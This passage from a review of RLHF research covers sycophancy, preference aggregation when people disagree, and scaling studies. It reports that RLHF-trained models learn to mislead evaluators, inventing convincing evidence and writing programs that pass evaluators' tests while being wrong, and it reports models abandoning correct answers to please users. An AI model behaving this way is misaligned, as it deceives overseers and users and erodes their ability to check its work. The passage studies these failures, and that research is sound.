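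In the other, the user objected after the model had answered: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their correct answers, while every fine-tuned model gave them up more often than its base model. Even among the fifth of answers they had held most firmly, the released models gave up between 6% and 52%. This behaviour was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tulu 3 but increased it in OLMo-2, and the study could not identify which part of the training data was responsible.

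Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can be a misleading measure of how much weight a model gives the user's claim. An answer changes only if the claim shifts the model by more than the original answer's lead. A shift of 2 in log-odds overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Fine-tuning made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, so a model could change fewer answers while giving the user's claim just as much weight. Such a model would also be harder to correct when it was wrong. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

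Other work suggests that sycophancy has more than these two forms. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal representations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The modes also respond most strongly to different inputs, which may make them easier to separate. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies have not measured what users themselves regard as sycophantic.

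### Convincing but wrong

Labellers can also approve a wrong answer because they can't find the mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such mistakes harder to find, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs.

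For the questions, they tried a general reward model trained on public chatbot comparisons and a specialised one trained on judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human labels for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests, and it agreed with an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator did.

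People then judged answers from before and after PPO, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows percentages before and after training. The last column covers only cases where both versions of the model were wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
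|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Questions, specialised reward | 6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the specialised reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

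The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

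When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than PPO, caused the misleading outputs. But the programming experiment used a stand-in for human approval, and the models were small. Evaluators with more time or better tools might also have caught more errors.

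### Are preferences the right target?

People's choices on factual questions can be checked against the correct answer, but many requests have no correct answer, which makes it less clear what a considered choice would be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the view that an aligned system should satisfy a person's preferences, or several people's combined preferences, as fully as possible. It argues that preferences are not basic, whether as facts about people, as evidence or as a standard for how a system should act.

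A student may prefer praise for an essay to criticism of it, but still value writing well. A comparison records the student's choice but not their reasons or longer-term aims. Predicting the choice more accurately doesn't help if those aims should count for more than the choice. Some preferences, such as a wish to humiliate someone, may also deserve no weight, even if the person would still hold them after reflection.

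An assistant can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, and hold them at different levels and over different periods. If a user comes to expect praise because an assistant constantly gives it, they will later rate praise more highly. We then can't tell from high satisfaction whether the assistant served the user's aims or reshaped them.

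Developers could elicit better preferences by asking people about an answer after they have acted on it or learned the facts. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people soon regret, but an assistant can influence long-term satisfaction too, and developers still have to decide whose later judgement counts.

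Who rates the answers may also matter. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own prompts will favour replies that share their misconceptions. They expect independent labellers to produce less sycophantic rewards, but have not tested this. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts, so the idea would apply to them directly.

Labellers can also have help. In the Skywork project, annotators with guidelines, search engines and AI assistants improved the reward model much more than annotators who saw only the conversation. Sharma and colleagues also mention pooling more people's judgements and using debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. But Wen and colleagues note that few studies of such help have tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

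*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) favours written rules about what a model must not do. It argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because one choice between two answers doesn't show whether the labeller chose an answer for its quality or because it agreed with them. This is too strong as a general claim, since labellers usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake. The argument is more persuasive for questions that labellers can't check.

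A principle can also correct a learned reward. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversations that their reward model scored, best-of-n selection produced fewer sycophantic replies. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. Subtracting this penalty, beta × ln [M(agree) / M(correct)], from the reward of every agreeing reply keeps agreement at its original level. In the example with beta at 0.5, the penalty is 0.86 and lowers agreement from 85% back to 50%. They have not trained a model with the penalty, and it requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement. A policy might learn to evade that detection.

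Developers also need tests to enforce written principles. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-launch checks did not measure sycophancy.

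## What happens when people disagree?

Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer answer A and the other 40% always prefer answer B. If the Bradley–Terry model is used to fit a single reward to their pooled choices, A's reward will be higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every labeller were nearly indifferent and picked A 60% of the time. In the first case, B is the better answer for two people in five, while in the second it hardly matters which answer anyone gets. The two cases look the same in pooled comparisons because these don't record who made each choice.

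Optimisation can then nearly eliminate B. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the best policy gives B 40% of the time with beta at 1, but only 1.7% of the time with beta at 0.1. Without a KL penalty, it never gives B. DPO optimises towards the same policy, so it has the same problem.

This does no harm if B is a common misconception. But if the labellers disagree about how blunt feedback should be, 40% of them get an assistant that suits them worse.

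### How much do people disagree?

Labellers on the GPT-3 project agreed with each other 73% of the time. Their disagreements reflect careless mistakes as well as real differences in taste, and the figure comes from a small group working on the same project.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness had average ratings of 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with the participant's own values had an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Participants therefore largely agreed that a model should be accurate, but not on whether it should share their values.

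The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the responses. Many of the conversations were about personal values or controversial subjects. The qualities participants had called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a response, so a survey is a poor substitute for judgements of actual responses.

Participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same responses, and their ratings therefore don't give a simple rate of disagreement. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the study may understate disagreement worldwide.

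Recruiting more varied labellers may not be enough. If all the responses being compared take the same side, the comparison can't show that a labeller would have preferred the other side. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) illustrates how standard ways of collecting comparisons miss certain preferences, and introduces Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture them.

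### Pooled comparisons as a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by its average chance of winning a comparison with the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

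This rule can favour a response that most people rank below another. In an example from the paper, three groups of labellers value three responses as follows:

| Share of labellers | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Among the labellers, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 65% and C wins 25%, so B gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards imply that 54% of labellers prefer B to A, when only 40% do. A also has a higher average value than B, at 6 compared with 2.8.

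B comes first only because it beats C so reliably. If the dataset compared only A and B, A would have the higher reward. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses depends on how often each response appears in the data.

Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average chance of winning would fall to 35% and A would come first.

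The fitted reward ranks responses by their average value when disagreement follows the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses. The ranking can be wrong when some responses divide people much more than others, as A does here. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though the few who need it lose far more than the others gain.

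When people disagree, no method can reliably tell from comparisons alone which response is better on average. Suppose half of the labellers prefer response B to response A, and the other half prefer A. B might be worth 3 more than A to the first half and 1 less to the second, or 1 more to the first half and 3 less to the second. B is better on average in the first case and worse in the second, but the labellers' comparisons are the same in both.

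### Preference collapse

In the opening example, B kept its 40% share when beta was 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this happens only if the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. Otherwise, B's share is

reference(B) × 0.4 / [reference(B) × 0.4 + reference(A) × 0.6]

If the reference policy gives B 10% of the time, the best policy gives it 6.9% of the time. If the reference policy gives B 1% of the time, the best policy gives it 0.7%. The bias can also work the other way. If the reference policy gives B 90% of the time, the best policy gives it 86%.

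In the extreme case, a minority preference practically disappears, which the researchers call preference collapse. A perfect reward model doesn't prevent it, and neither does replacing the KL divergence with a related measure. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the collapse to the absence of a KL penalty, but the formula shows that it can also happen with one.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model predicted that preferences would be split much more evenly. The researchers suspect that differences in length partly explain this, because a response's probability shrinks with every token. However, a view can be expressed in many ways, so one improbable response doesn't show that the model rarely expresses that view.

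Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − ln policy(y | x)

The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward), which restores the 60/40 split whatever the reference policy is. But there are so many nonsense strings that together they could take a large share of the probability. The practical version therefore applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keeps the usual KL term for the rest.

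The correction reduced the mismatch between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's predictions from 2.23 to 1.57 with Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 with OPT-1.3B. But the average Llama response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity, for which lower is better, rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The output also became less varied, with the study's measure of diversity falling from 1.05 to 0.79.

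Matching the population's preferences can satisfy fewer people than always giving the most popular answer. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. If a policy gives A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest, the chance that a user gets their preferred answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Always giving A would satisfy 60%. Matching makes more sense when someone wants to know what people think, as when a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish.

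### Does preference training make answers more alike?

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that preference training can reduce variety. In one study, RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, though not in every setting. In another, people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, the model trained by Ouyang and colleagues, produced less varied content.

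The paper's experiments show that fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. Outputs were less varied than the target data for some models and datasets and more varied for others, and further fine-tuning moved them closer to the target in both cases. But these experiments concern SFT, so they don't rule out a loss of variety from preference training.

A policy can become less varied without losing minority views. For example, variety falls when the policy stops writing bad answers, which is an improvement. It can fall even when nobody disagrees, because a small beta also magnifies small errors in the reward model.

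More direct evidence comes from a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which Xiao and colleagues cite. Language models in the study often gave the dominant opinion on a question a probability of more than 99%, although the population was much more divided.

### A distribution over rewards

A reward model can show that a response divides people if it outputs a range of rewards instead of one number. In one version of this method, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a mean reward m and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance that people prefer A to B is

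Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the chance is 76%. If both standard deviations are 3, it falls to 59%.

This model can nearly reproduce the results in the table of three groups, which no single set of rewards can fit. If A has a large standard deviation and B and C have small ones, A beats each of them about 60% of the time, while B still beats C 90% of the time.

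The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the combined data. The method therefore detected that the combined labels followed conflicting standards, without data on which standard each label followed.

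They also tested whether the reward models preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The distributional model in the table predicts a probability for each of several reward levels. Its cautious version takes the 1st percentile of the predicted rewards for a response as the score, so nearly all of the distribution lies above it.

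| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response preferred (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Cautious scoring roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary model, with little loss of accuracy. But the test covered reward models, not policies trained with them, and the disagreement came from different instructions rather than different values. Cautious scoring can also favour bland responses. In the table of three groups, the lowest value anyone gives is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so cautious scoring would select C, even though 90% of labellers rank it below B.

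### Separate rewards for different people

A distribution shows how much people disagree, but not who prefers what. If the reward model also receives the labeller's group or past choices as input, it can learn a separate reward for each group or person. In the opening example, a policy that took each user's group as input could give everyone their preferred answer.

Developers often don't know the groups in advance. Raheja and Pochhi describe a version of DPO that treats the labellers as a mixture of hidden types. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each labeller's type and fitting a model to each type. They also cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise comparisons.

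Isolated pairwise comparisons can look identical in populations with different preferences. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, even though half of the second population ranks B first and nobody in the first does.

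PRISM's data suit this because participants rated up to four responses to each opening prompt, and the dataset links their ratings to an anonymised profile. But dividing the comparisons among groups leaves fewer for learning each reward. Developers also lack a reliable test of personalised reward models, since even the best benchmark in *Personalized RewardBench* only weakly predicted the quality of the resulting policies.

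Personalisation also needs limits, because a user may prefer flattery or harmful advice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* treats the ability to represent diverse preferences as a useful step, but doesn't recommend that models follow every preference.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a preference model instead of assigning each response a reward. The model takes two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory means that no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

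The preference model can represent cycles, which can arise even when each person is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally common rankings, from best to worst:

- C, A, B
- B, C, A
- A, B, C

If two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a Bradley–Terry reward gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50/50 split for every pair. In this case, any policy that always gives the same response loses to one of the others two thirds of the time. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time and ties with every alternative.

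The Nash policy also responds smoothly to small changes in the population. If the third ranking rises to 36% and the other two fall to 32% each, A has the highest Bradley–Terry reward, so a policy that maximises that reward without a KL penalty always gives A. The Nash policy instead gives A, B and C 36%, 28% and 36% of the time.

But Nash learning doesn't protect every minority. In the opening example, 60% of people prefer A to B, so the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives A. In the table of three groups, it also always gives A, because A beats each alternative 60% of the time. This corrects the Borda count's choice of B, but the 40% who value A at 0 get nothing they want.

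Munos and colleagues approximated the equilibrium by having the policy compete with a mixture of itself and the reference policy. Each generates a response, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the policy's response, with a KL penalty. They proved that an idealised version, which uses a separate probability for each response instead of a neural network, converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

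The researchers then trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used PaLM 2 as the judge. The best Nash policy beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained to compete only with itself beat the RLHF policy 48.9% of the time, and one trained to compete only with the reference policy beat it 14.8% of the time. The researchers did not intend the experiment to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, since the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. Results from a single AI judge also can't show whether the method better serves people with different preferences.

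Later work has focused on making the training more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a simple form of self-play equivalent to online IPO. It proves that this method converges but finds a possible source of instability. It then proposes a stabilised version, proves that this version also converges, and applies it to language models.

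## What changes as models and preference datasets grow?

A developer who moves to a larger language model often also trains a larger reward model, collects more comparisons and optimises for longer. If the new assistant is better, any of these changes could be the reason, so researchers try to vary each one separately.

Reward models have had the most attention recently. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, measured how a new kind of reward model improves with size. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained ordinary reward models on up to 15 million comparisons from votes on a public forum. Raychev and colleagues varied the size of both the judge and the policy in their story-writing experiments.

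Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models with up to 200 billion parameters for *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the broadest study of the whole pipeline. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines the number of training prompts. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues studied whether larger models lose fine-tuned behaviour more easily. The table also lists three studies of over-optimisation from earlier sections.

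| Study | What grew | Range | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Reward model | 50 million to 1 billion parameters | Loss at telling language models apart | Falls steadily |
| Dou and colleagues | Reward model | 1.8 and 7 billion | Policy's average on 20 benchmarks | Rises by 0.6 to 3.6 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model and comparisons | 1.5 to 72 billion, up to 15 million pairs | Loss on preference tests | Depends on the kind of judgement |
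| Raychev and colleagues | Judge | 0.6 to 14 billion | Policy's rating by a 32-billion-parameter judge | Rises, less regularly if the judge reasons first |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy | 0.6 to 8 billion | The same rating | Rises |
| Hou and colleagues | Policy | 9 to 200 billion | Gain from RLHF on reasoning tests | Shrinks |
| Hou and colleagues | Reward model | 9 and 32 billion | Policy's average on five benchmarks | Rises by 0.6 to 1.6 points |
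| Hou and colleagues | Prompts for training the policy | Up to about 200,000 | Benchmark scores | Rise early, then level off |
| *Exploring Data Scaling Trends* | New prompts for training the policy | 10% to 50% of those collected | Overall performance | Falls |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model | 3 million to 3 billion | Gold reward | Rises |
| Aouad and colleagues | Comparisons | 600 to 300,000 | Highest gold reward reached | Rises more and more slowly |
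| Rafailov and colleagues | Policy, with direct methods | 1 to 6.9 billion | Win rate | Smallest model over-optimises most |
| Ji and colleagues | Fine-tuned model | 0.5 to 7 billion | Loss of fine-tuned behaviour after opposite training | Faster at first |

### Larger reward models

POLAR, a method from Dou and colleagues, trains a reward model in two stages. In the first stage, the reward model receives a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and learns to score the candidate higher when the same language model wrote both responses. A program can generate these examples without human labels. In the second stage, people rank three responses to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

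On the first task, the loss of five models followed a power law, where N is the number of parameters:

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

Because the exponent is so small, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only 2.9%, and going from 50 million to 1 billion parameters lowers it by 12%. Loss follows a similar curve with training compute, where ten times as much compute lowers it by 7.6%.

The curve closely fits how well the five models distinguish one language model from another, but it doesn't show how well they predict what people prefer. Dou and colleagues also trained versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters through both stages. The two versions had similar accuracy on preference tests, but policies trained with the larger one scored higher, by 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.9 for Qwen2.5 32B, and only about half a point for two others.

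Size also mattered less when the reward model had better training. With InternLM3 8B as the policy, increasing the reward model from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters raised the average score by 2.1 points for a conventional reward model and 0.6 points for POLAR. The policy scored 62.6 with the smaller POLAR model and 59.7 with the larger conventional one. Part of that lead came from the reference response that POLAR, unlike the conventional model, uses during reinforcement learning.

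### Some judgements improve more than others

Wang and colleagues took their comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other datasets.

On tests in which the worse answer had a planted flaw, such as a factual error, every model's loss fell as it trained on more pairs. Model size made a large difference on six tests with checkable answers, including mathematics and coding. The smallest model improved on none of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six.

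The remaining three tests measured general preferences, as judged by users of a chatbot website, trained annotators or GPT-4. More data did not lower the loss on these tests for any model size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

Length explains part of this result. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of Stack Exchange pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy then stayed about the same on the pairs where people preferred the longer answer and rose on the others. As the reward model relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who favour long answers.

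Wang and colleagues therefore corrected the scores for length and formatting. The largest model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three tests, though more data still did not help. The correction also rescaled the scores, so overconfidence can't fully explain the lack of improvement. Without rescaling, it could have, because widening every reward gap can raise the loss without changing how any pair is ranked. For example, a reward model that ranks a pair wrongly has a loss of 1.31 if its reward gap is 1 and 3.05 if the gap is 3.

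The choice of judge can change how much data seems useful. When the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 256 responses, the chosen responses' AlpacaEval score peaked after 600,000 training pairs, while their ArenaHard score kept improving until about 10 million. The reward model scored concise answers increasingly higher as its training data grew, and ArenaHard instructs its AI judge to value concision, while AlpacaEval does not.

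These results come from reward models that were trained on one community's votes and tested on other people's choices, so larger models may still be better at learning matters of taste. After fine-tuning on more relevant preference data, the 72-billion-parameter models predicted chatbot users' choices 1.8 to 3.1 points more accurately than the 7-billion-parameter ones.

### Larger judges in story writing

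Raychev and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size, even though story writing is largely a matter of taste. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained to predict votes on Reddit stories, labelled the smaller judges' training data and later rated the policies. The smaller judges therefore had to learn only one consistent standard, instead of predicting the tastes of different groups of people.

The researchers expressed quality as Elo ratings, in which a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. They averaged each policy's five highest ratings during training and fitted a formula to the results of 16 runs. The table shows the estimated gain from doubling each model's size.

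| Kind of judge | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasons first | 119 | 116 |

The formula explains 95% of the variation in the ratings, but the gain from a single increase in model size can differ a lot from the average. With an answer-only judge and a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the rating by 46 points. Going from 8 to 14 billion, which is less than a doubling, raised it by another 117. It can therefore be worth enlarging a judge that is already bigger than the policy.

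Results were less regular with judges that reasoned before answering. With the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a rating of 1,488 and the 14-billion-parameter one 1,437. The better way to divide 12 billion parameters between policy and judge also depended on the kind of judge. With an answer-only judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse, by 1,645 to 1,513. With a reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy and 8-billion-parameter judge did better, by 1,488 to 1,402. Neither comparison keeps compute equal, because a judge that reasons writes much more text.

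Highly rated writing could also be repetitive. When an answer-only judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point in training opened with the same line. The gains from size are therefore gains in one AI judge's ratings.

### More comparisons and more prompts

Wang and colleagues also compared sources of preference data by training a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On one benchmark, RMB, the model trained on Stack Exchange scored 76.7, compared with 66.1 for Quora and 59.5 for Reddit. Even a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 75.0. Careful voting on a technical site seems to have mattered more than covering the test's subjects.

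Forum votes can partly replace purpose-made labels. When researchers fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons, starting from a model already trained on forum votes instead of the original language model raised accuracy on a test of misleading answers by 7.7 points. With a different set of 800,000 comparisons, the gain was 2.3 points. At 72 billion parameters, starting from the forum-trained model raised accuracy by 6.6 points with the smaller dataset but slightly lowered it with the larger one.

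Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions, with up to 40 solutions to each. For training sets of the same size, having more questions improved best-of-n results more than having more solutions to each question.

Training the policy on more prompts helped much less. When Hou and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores in mathematics and coding soon levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends* reports that performance even fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper suggests that good prompts are scarce, so a larger set contains more poor ones. This agrees with the Skywork project, where careful curation improved a reward model more than millions of extra comparisons did.

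### Do larger policies gain less from RLHF?

Hou and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger policies benefited less from RLHF. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, a 9-billion-parameter policy improved by 4.4% on average across three reasoning tests, but a 200-billion-parameter policy improved by only 1.9%. They call this inverse scaling, a term that usually means larger models perform worse, although here the largest policy still improved. It also started from a higher level, so it had less room to improve.

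Dou and colleagues later trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with PPO, using the same seven reward models for each, so their results allow a check. The table shows each policy's average gain in points across 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Gain for the 7-billion-parameter policy | Gain for the 32-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 1.2 | 0.8 |
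| Skywork, 8 billion | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WorldPM, 72 billion | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| POLAR, 1.8 billion | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| POLAR, 7 billion | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The larger policy gained less with six of the seven reward models, which supports the 2024 finding. But with the best reward model, the two policies gained equally. This fits Hou and colleagues' suggestion that inaccurate rewards might be what limits RLHF. However, it is only one comparison between two policy sizes, and POLAR had the advantage of a reference response.

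The ratings in the story-writing study can't settle the matter, because a larger policy's high rating partly reflects how well it wrote before training.

Hou and colleagues also found that larger reward models helped with reasoning but not with everything. With four sampled responses per prompt, PPO raised the average on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. With 16 responses, the figures were 53.0 and 53.6, so sampling more responses narrowed the gap between the two reward models. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the smaller reward model clearly did better. The researchers suggest that the larger one had learned more of the noise in people's preferences.

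### Larger policies and longer optimisation

Findings differ on whether larger policies over-optimise sooner. Gao and colleagues saw almost no difference between policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, while Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model over-optimised first under direct methods. In the story-writing experiments with reasoning judges, larger policies over-optimised sooner. Ratings peaked near the end of about 460 training steps for the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, at around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

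These studies used different training methods and measured the amount of optimisation differently. For example, a larger policy may change more in each step, so if it peaks in fewer steps, it doesn't necessarily peak at a smaller KL divergence.

Allowing more optimisation can also help. With an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues found that lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 360 to 1,122. Not every reduction improved performance, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. A longer run might have shown a later decline.

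### Sycophancy and model size

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Yao and colleagues add that large models already did this after pretraining, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found more sycophancy in larger versions of Google's PaLM models. But when a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023, the models showed little or no sycophancy.

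Recent studies use more varied tests. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares models' answers with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. *SyPS* (2026) measures how much social cues in a prompt affect a model. Two studies cover models that process images as well as text. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), small models score fantasy characters, and *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) uses questions containing traps.

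| Study | Measure | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Repeating the user's preferred answer | Rises |
| *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* | Giving in to a user's opinion | Falls |
| *SyPS* | Sensitivity to social cues | No steady trend |
| *SycoPhantasy* | Sycophantic scoring of images | Falls |
| *Investigating VLM Hallucination* | Total sycophancy on trap questions | Mostly rises |

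The strongest correlation, −0.96 in *SycoPhantasy*, is weaker evidence than it looks because its reported p-value corresponds to only six models. In *SyPS*, the 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely, so differences in training can evidently matter as much as size. The trap questions are also ambiguous evidence, since inconsistent answers may result from confusion rather than sycophancy.

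The results may disagree because the 2022 tests asked about opinions, while several newer ones ask about facts. A larger model has usually learned more facts and can be more confident in a correct answer, so a user's claim has to shift that confidence further before the answer changes. Knowing more facts may not make its answers to political or philosophical questions any harder to change. Yao and colleagues showed that a model can change fewer answers while giving a claim just as much weight, but their main experiments used models of similar size. No study here has tested this explanation by measuring both how often answers change and how much weight the claim receives across a wide range of model sizes.

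Larger models can be sycophantic even on factual questions. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, an incorrect opinion from the user lowered every model's accuracy. Larger models also tended to be more confident in their answers, including when they had abandoned a correct one, so a user would have less reason to suspect that the model had changed its answer only to match their opinion.

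The amount of preference data can also affect sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on random subsets of a dataset. Sycophancy rose with the number of comparisons, roughly as fast as the models learned the DPO objective. About 75,000 comparisons produced as much sycophancy as the full dataset, so randomly removing over 70% of the data would not change the result. This suggests many examples each contribute a little, which makes sycophancy hard to fix by filtering.

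The paper goes too far in concluding that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself. Yao and colleagues report that DPO reduced sycophancy in Tulu 3, so the content of the comparisons must matter too.

### Do larger models return to their pretrained behaviour?

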